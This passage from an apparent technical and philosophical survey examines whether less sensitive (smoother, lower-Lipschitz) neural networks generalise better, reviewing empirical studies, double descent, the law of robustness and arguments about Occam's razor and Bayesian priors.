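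Rosca, who worked on both studies, draws the same conclusion in the thesis, where changes to the optimiser recover the performance gain from smoothing in reinforcement learning. An improvement after smoothing therefore does not by itself show that the preference for smooth functions was right. A fair test needs a comparison that makes the same change to the updates without constraining the function, or at least a measurement showing that the better network is smoother.

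The result may not carry over to ordinary supervised learning, where the data stay fixed and the true function may well be smooth. But the same confusion can arise there. Newhouse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 45% accuracy, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The first kept more of its accuracy when they altered the images to mislead the classifiers. However, they had trained the first with Muon and a spectral cap and the second with AdamW and weight decay, so the comparison changed the optimiser as well as the constraint.

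## Whether less sensitive networks generalise better

If smoothness is a good basis for choosing among networks that fit the training data equally well, the less sensitive ones should do better on new data. In large collections of image classifiers, they usually do. The evidence that low sensitivity causes the better performance is much weaker, and some measures of smoothness predict test performance poorly.

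### Networks with perfect training accuracy

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They chose each network's settings at random from 1 to 65,536 units per layer, 2 to 65 layers, five activation functions and five optimisers. They compared the 2,160 networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so for these networks it equals the error rate on test images.

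The gap correlated strongly with the average Jacobian norm of the class probabilities, measured on test images. Networks with a smaller norm made fewer mistakes. The same was true on the image datasets CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Training loss was a poor predictor by comparison. The best CIFAR-10 network had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some networks that generalised worse.

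Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Networks had smaller generalisation gaps and smaller Jacobian norms when trained on true labels rather than random ones, on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images rather than only the originals, and with small batches rather than all 50,000 images at once. ReLU networks were less sensitive and generalised better than networks using the HardSigmoid, an activation function that is flat outside a short interval. This is a little surprising, since a ReLU's output has no upper limit.

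Two of these comparisons are imperfect. Few of the networks trained on altered images reached 100% accuracy on the original training set, although all of them had higher test accuracy than their counterparts. The full-batch networks used a different optimisation algorithm, L-BFGS, so those pairs differed in more than batch size. In every pair, the researchers changed something else and observed sensitivity, rather than changing sensitivity directly.

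### Sensitivity near the training data

In the same study, Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured how its sensitivity, given by the Jacobian norm, varied along ellipses through the space of images. On an ellipse through three training images, the norm dropped sharply near each image. It was higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. On random ellipses, which pass nowhere near real digits, it stayed roughly uniform.

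Confidence could explain part of this drop, because near the training images the winning class's probability is close to 1 and barely changes with the logits. But Novak and colleagues also counted how often units switched between the linear pieces of their activation functions along each path. This count doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and it was also lower near the training images.

Counting switches was less useful for comparing networks. The count did not follow the generalisation gap when the optimiser changed, and it did not work for comparing networks of different sizes, because a larger network has more units to switch.

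### Confidence and the Jacobian norm

The Jacobian norm has its own weakness on individual test images. Some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones. Novak and colleagues explain this with an approximation. If the logits have similar slopes everywhere, the slope of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. A confident mistake can therefore have a lower norm than a confident correct answer. The images with the highest norms were still mostly misclassified.

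The average norm over test images thus partly measures how often a network is unsure, and a network that is unsure about many images will probably misclassify many of them. That could produce much of the correlation even if the networks' logits were equally steep. Novak and colleagues also remark in a footnote that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well, which is consistent with this explanation. This matters for the Lipschitz case because researchers usually bound the Lipschitz constant of the logits.

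The study covers only image classification with fully connected networks.

### Double descent

In double descent, test error falls as a network gets larger, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit the training set (the interpolation threshold), and then falls again. The first fall and rise match the textbook account, in which a model that is too small misses the pattern and a larger one fits the noise. The second fall is surprising because the even larger networks also fit the noise.

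Belkin's explanation is that a model at the threshold has almost no choice of function, while a larger one can fit the same data more smoothly. The three training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1) give a small example with polynomials on the interval from 0 to 3:

| Polynomial | Coefficients | Fits all three points? | Smallest Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (least squares) | 2 | no | 0.29 |
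| Quadratic | 3 | yes, in one way | 1.33 |
| Cubic | 4 | yes, in infinitely many ways | 1.11 |

The quadratic through the three points is (4x − x²)/3, and its steepest slope is 4/3. Adding c·x(x − 1)(x − 3), which is zero at all three points, gives a cubic that also fits them. Setting c = −2/27 lowers the steepest slope to 10/9, but other values of c can make the cubic arbitrarily steep. Extra coefficients therefore help only if the learning method favours gentler fits.

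Researchers have tested whether real networks follow this pattern, using different measures of sensitivity. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18 classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and found that geometric complexity rose and fell with the test loss. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and found that the largest Jacobian norm at any training image, the average norm and the product bound all peaked near the interpolation threshold.

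Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s with up to 20% of the training labels randomised. Their "empirical Lipschitz constant" is an average, the root mean square of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the training images. It too peaked at the interpolation threshold, as did the product bound. The average also peaked there when computed on test images and on random noise, so the effect isn't confined to inputs near the training data.

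Their measurements during training suggest how the peak arises. All the networks started out nearly flat and became steeper as they fitted the data. Wide networks fitted every label quickly and then levelled off. Networks near the threshold took far longer and kept getting steeper as they fitted the last few labels. Their weights also ended up furthest from their initial values, relative to the size of those values.

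Gamba and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision transformers, which apply self-attention to patches of an image, as did Khromov and Singh. Gamba and colleagues also trained eight-layer transformers to translate text, and the slope of the loss with respect to the input peaked near the threshold. The translation result is weaker evidence about smoothness, because the slope of the loss depends on the size of the network's errors as well as the steepness of its outputs.

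Low sensitivity doesn't always mean low test error. Dherin and colleagues plotted test loss against geometric complexity and got a rough U-shape, with the lowest loss at an intermediate value. Very narrow networks can be smooth because they have failed to learn the pattern, like the straight line in the table. The smoothness account therefore applies only when comparing networks that fit the training data.

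Khromov and Singh offer a partial reason why steepness should matter. Training the same network from different random starting weights gives different functions, and the variance among their predictions contributes to the expected test error. They prove an upper bound on this variance that grows with the square of the Lipschitz constant. A small constant therefore helps keep the variance low, though the variance can still be low when the constant is large. The experiments can't establish whether smoothness itself reduces test error, because width could affect both separately.

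### The law of robustness

There is a theoretical reason to expect small networks to be steep once they fit noisy data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a function with p parameters is trained on n examples with d input numbers each, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². If the function's mean squared training error is below σ² by at least ε, it must have fitted some of the noise, and with high probability

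K ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting the data with a K that doesn't grow with n or d therefore takes on the order of nd parameters, whereas fitting without regard to smoothness takes only about n.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, each +1 or −1. It has three steps:

1. Take one fixed K-Lipschitz function. In high dimensions, such a function is close to its own average at almost every input, so it can't easily be near +1 at many inputs and near −1 at many others. The chance that it matches the label at a typical example is at most about exp(−d/K²).
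2. The examples are independent, so the chance that it matches all n is at most about exp(−nd/K²).
3. A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/K², which rearranges to K ≥ √(nd/p).

Step 1 uses the theorem's main assumption about the inputs, isoperimetry, which holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough in that case. A function can place a smooth bump at each training input, with its height set by the label. Storing the centres and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers, and the bumps don't have to be steep because the inputs are far apart.

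CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is 153.6 million. The largest ResNet18 that Gamba and colleagues trained has 11.2 million parameters. By the formula, its minimum K is √(153.6/11.2), or about 3.7, times the minimum for a network with nd parameters. Only the ratio means much, because the formula leaves out constants.

The figure of 154 million is probably too high for real photographs, which vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that an "effective dimension" can replace d. With the estimate of about 10 dimensions for photographs of one class, nd falls to 500,000. For MNIST, they use an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by another group, accuracy under small adversarial changes jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising slowly at 3 million.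 Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. Their estimate does not match the experiments closely, but it is closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example.

The result depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and gets a lower bound without the factor d, so around n parameters (which would be 50,000 for CIFAR-10) may be enough on some data. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves versions of the law for functions with several outputs, for less tightly concentrated inputs and for examples that depend on earlier ones. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension from squared error to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. Peter also describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues that replaces K with the average distance to the decision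 boundary, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.

The law fits the double-descent measurements fairly well. It puts no lower limit on K for networks below the threshold, because they can't fit the noise. Above the threshold, the limit falls as p grows, so it is highest for the smallest networks that can fit the noise. But a lower limit doesn't force large networks to be smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random-feature models, with only the last layer trained, stayed sensitive however large they became. The law also doesn't show that a smooth fit will generalise, and it doesn't apply at all to labels without noise.

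### Random labels and label noise

Two of the studies seem to disagree about label noise, though their experiments differed in several ways. Novak and colleagues found that random labels made networks more sensitive, while Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell as they mislabelled more of the training set.

| | Novak and colleagues | Dherin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | all labels random | 0% to 25% of labels wrong |
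| Jacobian of | class probabilities | logits |
| Inputs | test images | training images |
| Time of measurement | after fitting every training label | at the highest test accuracy |
| Sensitivity with noise | higher | lower |

The most important difference is probably when the networks were measured. A network can reach its best test accuracy before it has memorised the wrong labels. Gamba and colleagues saw this in networks near the interpolation threshold, trained with 20% of the labels randomised. Test error fell quickly at first, then rose as the networks slowly fitted the remaining labels and became steeper. Novak and colleagues measured only networks that had finished memorising.

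Measuring geometric complexity on the logits could also lower its value for noisy data. Suppose a network has learned the true classes and treats the wrong labels as random. If 5% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the nine other classes, its loss is lowest when it gives the true class a probability of 0.95 and each other class about 0.0056. The true class's logit must then exceed each of the others by ln(171), or about 5.1. With 25% wrong labels, the best gap is ln(27), or about 3.3. If the network shrinks all its logits to match, geometric complexity falls by almost 60% without changing any predicted class.

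Dherin and colleagues give another explanation. Earlier work had shown that label noise during training pushes the network towards smaller gradients with respect to its parameters, and they argue that this also pushes it towards smaller input gradients. Their experiment doesn't separate this effect from the other two.

Khromov and Singh's results help reconcile the findings. They trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. As they shuffled more labels, the largest Jacobian norm rose as long as the network could fit them, and then fell. The fall makes sense in the extreme case where labels of +1 and −1 have nothing to do with the input and the network can't memorise them. Its best prediction is then 0 everywhere, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Wider networks also fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

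So memorising wrong labels makes a network steeper, while training on noisy labels without memorising the wrong ones can make it flatter. To test this directly, researchers could use one measure of steepness on the same networks twice, first at their best test accuracy and again after they have fitted every wrong label.

### Large comparisons of measures

Most of the studies so far tested one or two measures of sensitivity. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared 40 possible predictors of the generalisation gap on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers and varied seven settings, including width, depth, learning rate and batch size.

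Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks by generalisation gap. A pair of networks counts +1 if the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average over all pairs, Kendall's τ, runs from −1 to 1. A high τ can be misleading, because one setting may affect both the measure and the gap. They therefore also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. In their experiments, a measure based only on a network's depth would score 0.362 over all pairs but 0.11 when settings were varied one at a time.

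Many measures based on the norms of the weights predicted generalisation poorly. The generalisation bound based on the product of the layers' spectral norms had a very strong negative correlation with generalisation, so it tended to rank the networks in the wrong order. The best measures overall were based on sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the parameters, rather than the inputs, change slightly.

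This failure is good evidence against using the product of spectral norms to predict generalisation, but only weak evidence against the smoothness account, because the product is a poor stand-in for the network's actual Lipschitz constant, especially in deep networks. The failure is also a reason for caution about the double-descent results, where the same product followed the test error closely. Those experiments varied only width, which Jiang and colleagues name as a pitfall.

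Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory of generalisation should hold under every kind of change, so they judged each measure by its worst case. Using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, they tested whether 24 measures could predict which network in a pair had the larger generalisation gap. Every measure was always wrong for at least one kind of change.

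The results were more mixed when only one setting varied at a time. Most measures could predict the effect of a larger training set, but all had trouble with width and depth. Norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did, so they are useful, but only for some changes. And because all 24 measures failed the standard, smoothness's failure is no particular reason to reject it in favour of a rival.

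Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to show how a measure can predict performance without causing it. One valid bound on the classifier's error rate is proportional to the length of its weight vector. Multiplying the weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times larger but changes no predictions, so the bound is informative only because of how training chose the weights.

### Changing smoothness directly

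Experiments that deliberately lower sensitivity give better evidence of causation than correlations do. Dherin and colleagues added geometric complexity to the training loss of a fully connected MNIST classifier, using five penalty strengths with five runs each. As the penalty grew, geometric complexity fell and test accuracy rose. They found the same result with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, but with only one short run per setting. They also cite earlier work by Sokolić and colleagues in which a penalty on the Jacobian raised test accuracy.

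Khromov and Singh tested double descent more directly by adding a penalty that enforced a smaller Lipschitz constant. The peaks in both the test loss and the Lipschitz bounds became less pronounced, as one would expect if steepness near the threshold causes some of the extra error.

A penalty also changes the training updates, so these interventions don't isolate the effect of smoothness. In the Atari experiments, the changes to the updates accounted for most of the benefit of spectral normalisation. A penalty can also increase error, as it did slightly in most of the settings with one input in Shi and colleagues' regression simulations.

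A penalty that fails to help is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that ordinary training may already favour low values of the quantity it penalises, which would leave the penalty little to add. Khromov and Singh suggest this is one reason explicit Lipschitz penalties have had limited practical use outside a few specialised areas.

Enforcing smoothness can also do harm. A tight Lipschitz bound nearly halved the accuracy of Newhouse and colleagues' language model, probably because it made the training text harder to fit rather than because the model fitted the text and then generalised badly.

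## Whether Occam's razor justifies choosing the smoothest fit

Less sensitive networks often do better on new data. People who appeal to Occam's razor offer a reason to expect this, and their argument has four premises:

1. The training data leave many functions that fit.
2. A learner cannot avoid preferring some of these functions to others.
3. It should prefer the simplest function that fits.
4. The smoothest function that fits is the simplest.

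The learner should therefore choose the smoothest function that fits. Belkin calls this the "maximum smoothness" principle and applies it to functions "that fit the data perfectly". The idea comes from an earlier paper, *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), which described choosing the smoothest perfect fit as "a form of Occam's razor".

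Many functions fit the data, because adding c sin(2πx) to fit A gives another fit for each value of c. Some preference among them is unavoidable, since returning one prediction at x = 2.25 rules out all the others, and by the no-free-lunch theorem no way of choosing is best for every target. It is only roughly true that the smoothest fit is the simplest, because a function such as 1000x is steep but has a very short formula.

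That leaves the claim that a learner should prefer the simplest fit. Defining "simplest" as "smoothest" makes the fourth premise true by definition, but it also makes the third premise the same as the conclusion. The argument needs a reason to prefer simple functions, and that reason has to apply to the kind of simplicity that smooth functions have.

Belkin and colleagues' 2019 explanation of double descent shows that a larger class of functions can contain smoother exact fits, but not that smoother fits predict better. In one illustration, they fitted ten data points with sums of randomly chosen ReLUs, and the norm of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 ReLUs to 159 with 4,000. They say only that smoothness seems appropriate for the datasets they consider. In a later survey, Belkin expects the smoother fit to predict better only on the assumption that smoothness is the "right" inductive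 bias.

### What learning theory proves about simple classes

Statistical learning theory does prove a link between simplicity and generalisation, but the simplicity belongs to a class of functions. The proof is short when the class is finite. Take one classifier, fixed before anyone sees the data. By a standard inequality, the probability that its error rate on n training examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For a class of N classifiers, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

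ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a training error within ε of its true error, including the one the learner picks after seeing the data. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.023 for a thousand classifiers and 0.030 for a million. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces the number of classifiers as the measure of size. A class has such a guarantee for every data distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

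Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses this result to make a "means-ends" argument that a learner must keep its function class simple to get the guarantee. The argument also limits how simple the class should be, because the guarantee only compares the learner's choice with the other functions in the class. If the class is too small, they may all be bad, so the learner must also use knowledge about the problem.

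The formula depends on the number of classifiers, N, but not on what they look like, so a thousand wildly oscillating classifiers listed in advance get the same guarantee as a thousand smooth ones. A class with a single member gets the strongest guarantee, with ε about 0.014, however complicated that member is. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" in arguments of this type. Simplicity is linked to the guarantee only indirectly, through the size of the class. Under most measures of simplicity, there are fewer simple functions than complex ones, so a class of simple functions tends to be small, though a small class need not contain simple functions.

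Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the maximum-smoothness principle on this basis. The classical theory proves that a property of classes helps generalisation, so the result can reasonably be called a form of Occam's razor. Defenders of the new principle assume that single functions with a certain property, such as a low norm, predict well. Calling that property "simplicity" makes the assumption look like an established rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no theorem for individual functions comparable to the classical one for classes.

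Bounds based on norms and margins use the trained network's norm to pick out a class of networks, then bound the whole class rather than the trained network specifically. PAC-Bayes compression bounds do concern the trained network, and some of them are informative for large networks. However, they depend on a prior over networks chosen beforehand, and they are tight only if the networks that fit the data are highly compressible under that prior, which depends on the data.

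The VC dimension is also more robust than smoothness. It depends only on which labellings a class can produce, so describing the inputs in new coordinates doesn't change it. New coordinates can change a single function's smoothness, as they did when y and z swapped Lipschitz constants.

The objection doesn't show that smooth fits predict badly. As Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge, the classical theory doesn't guarantee low error either without assumptions about which functions are good. Without them, it guarantees only that training error will be close to true error. That is still useful, because a badly chosen class will produce a high training error, and the learner can then try another. But a learner that fits every label exactly has zero training error whether or not its function predicts well.

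### Classes ordered by steepness

A defender of smoothness can reply that the Lipschitz constant K does define classes. The 1-Lipschitz functions are all 2-Lipschitz, the 2-Lipschitz functions are all 3-Lipschitz, and so on, and each class has limited capacity if the learner insists on a margin. On the interval from 0 to 1, a K-Lipschitz score can give alternating labels with a margin of 0.5 to at most K + 1 inputs. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap between training error and true error is then at most

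√((K + 1)/n),

provided that the training error counts every example with a margin below 0.5 as a mistake.

Vladimir Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation selects the function with the lowest sum of training error and a bound like this one. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and two candidate functions, one with K = 9 that gets 5% of the examples wrong and one with K = 99 that gets them all right. The sums are 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and 0 + 0.32 = 0.32, so the method selects the smoother function despite its errors. If another function with K = 9 fitted all the labels, its sum would be 0.10 and the method would select that one instead.

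Learning theory supports choosing a smooth exact fit when the input is one-dimensional and the labels are clean. The support is much weaker for images, because the capacity of the K-Lipschitz functions grows exponentially with the input dimension. It disappears when the labels are noisy. If noise gives opposite labels to two of the 1,000 training examples that are 0.001 apart, fitting both with a margin of 0.5 requires a K of at least 1,000. The bound on the error rate is then greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. For noisy data, the theory supports accepting a less exact fit in return for smoothness, but the maximum-smoothness principle always requires an exact fit.

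Belkin argues that other measures of capacity would do little better. Suppose random labels replace a share q of the true labels in both the training and test data of a two-class problem. About half of the replacements are wrong by chance, so no classifier can have a true error below q/2. An exact fit has a training error of 0, so the gap between its training error and true error is at least q/2. Any correct bound on the gap must be at least that large, and an informative one must also be below 1/2, the error of a random guess. With q = 0.8, the bound has to lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Known bounds contain constants and logarithmic factors that make them far too loose to fall in that range.

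Exact fits can still do well in these conditions. Belkin describes experiments from 2018 with kernel machines, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The experiments used two measures of similarity between inputs at distance r, the Gaussian kernel exp(−r²/2) and the Laplace kernel exp(−r). For each kernel, exactly one weighted sum fits all the labels. The researchers randomised increasing shares of the labels in several datasets, fitted all the labels exactly, including the random ones, and compared the test error with the lowest error any classifier could achieve. Both kernels came close to that minimum, and the Laplace kernel stayed very close even when 80% of the labels were random.

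This is good evidence for the principle as a working rule, because a kernel machine returns the lowest-norm function of all the exact fits in the kernel's function space. It is also evidence against justifying the rule by capacity bounds, because the machines performed well where such bounds are uninformative.

One of Belkin's examples suggests a different explanation for their success. In it, a triangle, or its equivalent in d dimensions, has a training example at each of its d + 1 corners. The true label is 1 everywhere, but noise has changed one corner's label to −1. The learner fits a linear function to all the corners and uses its sign as the prediction. The predictions are wrong only in a half-size copy of the shape around the mislabeled corner, which has 1/2ᵈ of the volume, or about a thousandth in ten dimensions.

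If the good corners are each a distance of 1 from the bad one, along perpendicular directions, the fitted function has a Lipschitz constant of 2√d. In ten dimensions this is about 6.3, while the true function is constant. The fit is almost always right despite being much steeper, because it is wrong only near the noisy example. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, in which an exact fit is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise. On that account, the smoothness that matters is that of the simple part, and the whole function may be quite steep.

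### Three smoothest fits to the same points

The kernel experiments also used a different measure of smoothness from the Lipschitz constant. With one input, the squared norm for the Laplace kernel is

½ ∫ (f² + f′²) dx

over the whole number line. It penalises the function's average squared size and average squared slope, but sets no limit on how steep the function can be over a short stretch.

Three fits pass exactly through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), and each is the smoothest by some measure, but they give different values at x = 2. Fit A, which minimises the average squared slope and ties for the smallest K, gives 1. The fit with the lowest Laplace norm gives 1/cosh(1), or about 0.65, because the norm penalises size and so pulls the fit towards zero between neighbouring points. Its Lipschitz constant between 0 and 3 is about 1.31, so it is not among the fits with the smallest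 K. The fit with the lowest Gaussian norm curves upwards between the last two points and gives about 1.24.

Belkin's wording, "some notion of functional smoothness", allows any of these. The principle therefore makes no prediction at x = 2 until someone chooses a notion of smoothness, and if one notion works well, that is only indirect evidence for another.

### Smoothness as a fact about the problem

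A second reply is to drop the general rule and treat smoothness as a factual assumption about the true function. If that assumption is correct, a learner has good reason to prefer smooth fits, whether or not they are simple.

A theorem from March 2026 makes this version exact. In *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation*, de Oliveira, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention Occam's razor as motivation, but their proof doesn't use it. Suppose that the true function g has Lipschitz constant L, that every label is within ε of g's value, and that no input is further than h from a training input. Among all functions within ε of every label, the learner picks one with the smallest Lipschitz constant. Its error is then at most

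2(Lh + ε)

at every input. The true function g is itself within ε of every label, so the learner's function cannot be steeper than g. The bound then follows as it did for exact labels: the two functions differ by at most 2ε at the nearest training input and drift apart by at most 2Lh from there.

The learner doesn't need to know L. This is a real advantage over methods that need a limit on K beforehand.

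It is also a theorem linking a property of one function to its accuracy on new inputs, which resembles the missing link that Sterkenburg and colleagues ask for, but the guarantee depends on L. For the three training points on the interval from 0 to 3, h is 1 and ε is 0. The error is guaranteed to be at most 2 if fit A is the true function, and at most about 65 if fit B is. The second bound is useless because fit B's values lie between about −4 and 6. The training data are the same in both cases, so the guarantee, like the compression bounds, is only as good as the assumption about the problem.

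De Oliveira and colleagues also tested the method on a system of three differential equations. They trained networks on 527 exact examples and measured the mean squared error on 10,000 new inputs. An ordinary network, with a measured Lipschitz constant of at least 76, had an error of 0.28. A network trained to minimize a bound on K had an error of 0.0012, more than 200 times lower.

The details are less favourable to choosing the smoothest fit. The true function is a known formula with a Lipschitz constant of about 5.28 by the gradient rule, but the steepest slope between any two training examples was only 4.33. The table shows four networks that all fitted the training examples with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁷.

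| Training method | Measured K | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on K held at 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.0036 |
| Bound on K held at 4.54 | 4.42 | 0.0019 |
| Smallest bound, tighter layer design | 4.60 | 0.0012 |
| Smallest bound, spectral normalisation | 5.10 | 0.0007 |

The error fell as the networks became steeper and approached the true constant. The spectral version did best, probably because its bound of 8.0 was so loose that the network could be as steep as the true function. These are single results on one small problem, but they support avoiding needless steepness more than they support minimising K.

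Whether the smoothness assumption is true depends on the subject. Novak and colleagues defend it for natural images but warn that it may fail in weather forecasting. Small differences in today's atmosphere can grow into large differences in next week's weather, so the true function from one to the other is steep, and a learner that always chose the smoothest fit would be making a false assumption.

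Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible sources of support for the assumption. The most ambitious is a general belief that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes a similar belief about the laws of nature as a basic principle of inductive reasoning. Chen accepts that nothing can ultimately justify the principle, but argues that people must adopt some such principle to explain how and why induction works. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general belief in simplicity hard to accept. The success of machine learning also can't justify the belief if the belief is meant to explain that success.

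Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they collect, sort and standardise them. This is more plausible for a curated collection of photographs than for internet text, which people do little more than gather.

The most modest option is to defend the assumption one domain at a time. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Batterman and Woodward, who argue that natural images share particular statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to find. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found ReLU networks nearly optimal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data. Findings like these can justify a preference for smooth functions in some domains and count against it in others. But this defence no longer relies on Occam's razor, because evidence about the domain justifies the preference and calling smooth functions simple adds nothing.

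### Smoothness as a prior

Bayesians can express the preference as a prior, which assigns each function a probability before the data arrive. Afterwards, the odds between two functions are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each function. Fits A and B have the same values at the training inputs, so the labels are equally probable under both and the ratio is 1. If the prior odds were 1,000 to 1 in favour of fit A, they are still 1,000 to 1, so the training data do not support the preference for the smoother fit.

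Bayesian statistics contains a form of Occam's razor that doesn't need a prior favouring simple functions. It compares families of functions by their evidence, the average probability that a family's members give the data. For a family with one adjustable number, the evidence is roughly the probability given by the best-fitting member, multiplied by the Occam factor, which is the share of the prior range that still fits the data.

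One hypothesis is that the true function is fit A. Another is that it is A(x) + c sin(2πx), with c equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. A fourth measurement at x = 2.25 gives 1, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. Only values of c between −0.1 and 0.1 now fit, which is 0.2 out of a range of 20. The Occam factor is 1/100, so the measurement favours fit A by 100 to 1. This result doesn't depend on assuming that smooth functions are more probable. It arises because the flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over a much wider range of possible measurements.

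With only the original three points, however, every value of c fits, so the Occam factor is 1 and the two hypotheses have the same evidence. This form of the razor therefore has no effect on the choice among exact fits, which is the choice the maximum-smoothness principle is supposed to settle.

The Bayesian form of Occam's razor is hard to apply to neural networks. The usual approximation makes the evidence for a network fall as its number of parameters rises, which would favour small networks. Novak and colleagues suspect that this approximation fails, partly because it leaves out how quickly the volume of usable weight settings grows with a network's width. They suggest that large networks may put most of their probability on simple functions. If so, the evidence for a large and a small network could be nearly equal, and which network has more would depend on the dataset.

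A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, with strong correlation between values at nearby inputs. A common choice for the correlation at distance r is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length-scale. If the values have a standard deviation of 1, the slope at any input has a standard deviation of 1/ℓ, so doubling the length-scale halves the typical slope. This is a softer preference than a limit on the Lipschitz constant K, because it makes steep functions improbable without ruling them out.

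When the labels are exact, the average prediction of a Gaussian process equals the lowest-norm fit of the kernel machine with the same kernel. A Bayesian with this prior would therefore follow Belkin's principle in its kernel form. The next table gives the results for the three training points at four length-scales.

| Length-scale ℓ | Typical slope | Prediction at x = 2 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
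| 0.5 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The data are strong evidence against the smoothest of these priors, because functions with a length-scale of 4 almost never rise by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then level off. So a Bayesian can learn from the data how much smoothness to expect, and can do so quite precisely with thousands of examples. But three points barely distinguish length-scales of 0.5 and 1, which give very different predictions at x = 2. The comparison also covers only the priors on the list. If fits A and B agree at every training input, no training set can rule out a prior that gives fit B the probability this one gives fit A.

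Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work by Wilson and Izmailov, who used Gaussian processes to reproduce the random-label experiments. The processes could fit random labels because their prior rules nothing out, and they did well on real labels because the prior favours functions that happen to suit images. The account is coherent and useful, but justifying the prior requires a reason to expect those functions to suit images. A Bayesian can draw that reason from knowledge of the domain or from results on similar datasets. Someone who gives smooth functions a high prior probability only because they are simple has restated the third premise as a probability, not justified it.

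### Norton and Sterkenburg on assumptions about the world

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can defend a preference for simplicity without assuming anything about the world. Norton (2021), in *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, argues that no one can, and that when an appeal to simplicity works, it is shorthand for background facts that would take longer to state.

In Norton's example, people interpret bird tracks on a beach using what they know about birds. Everyone infers one bird from a single line of alternating left and right prints, rather than two one-legged birds hopping in perfect step, because one-legged birds are rare. One bird also seems the simpler explanation. Further along, tracks criss-cross the sand in all directions. One bird would again be the simplest explanation, but nobody believes it because flocks are common.

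Norton analyses curve fitting in the same way. A rule such as "try straight lines before parabolas" works only if errors enter the data in the way the method assumes, the variables suit the problem, and the curves that the method tries first correspond to the most likely or strongest processes. For input smoothness, the background fact would be that nearby inputs usually have similar outputs, with "nearby" measured in a suitable way.

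Norton does accept simplicity as a reason to test a hypothesis early, though not as a reason to think it true. In 1929 Edwin Hubble proposed that galaxies recede at a speed proportional to their distance. Trying this straight-line fit first was sensible even if the true relation was more complicated, because new data would soon have exposed a mistake.

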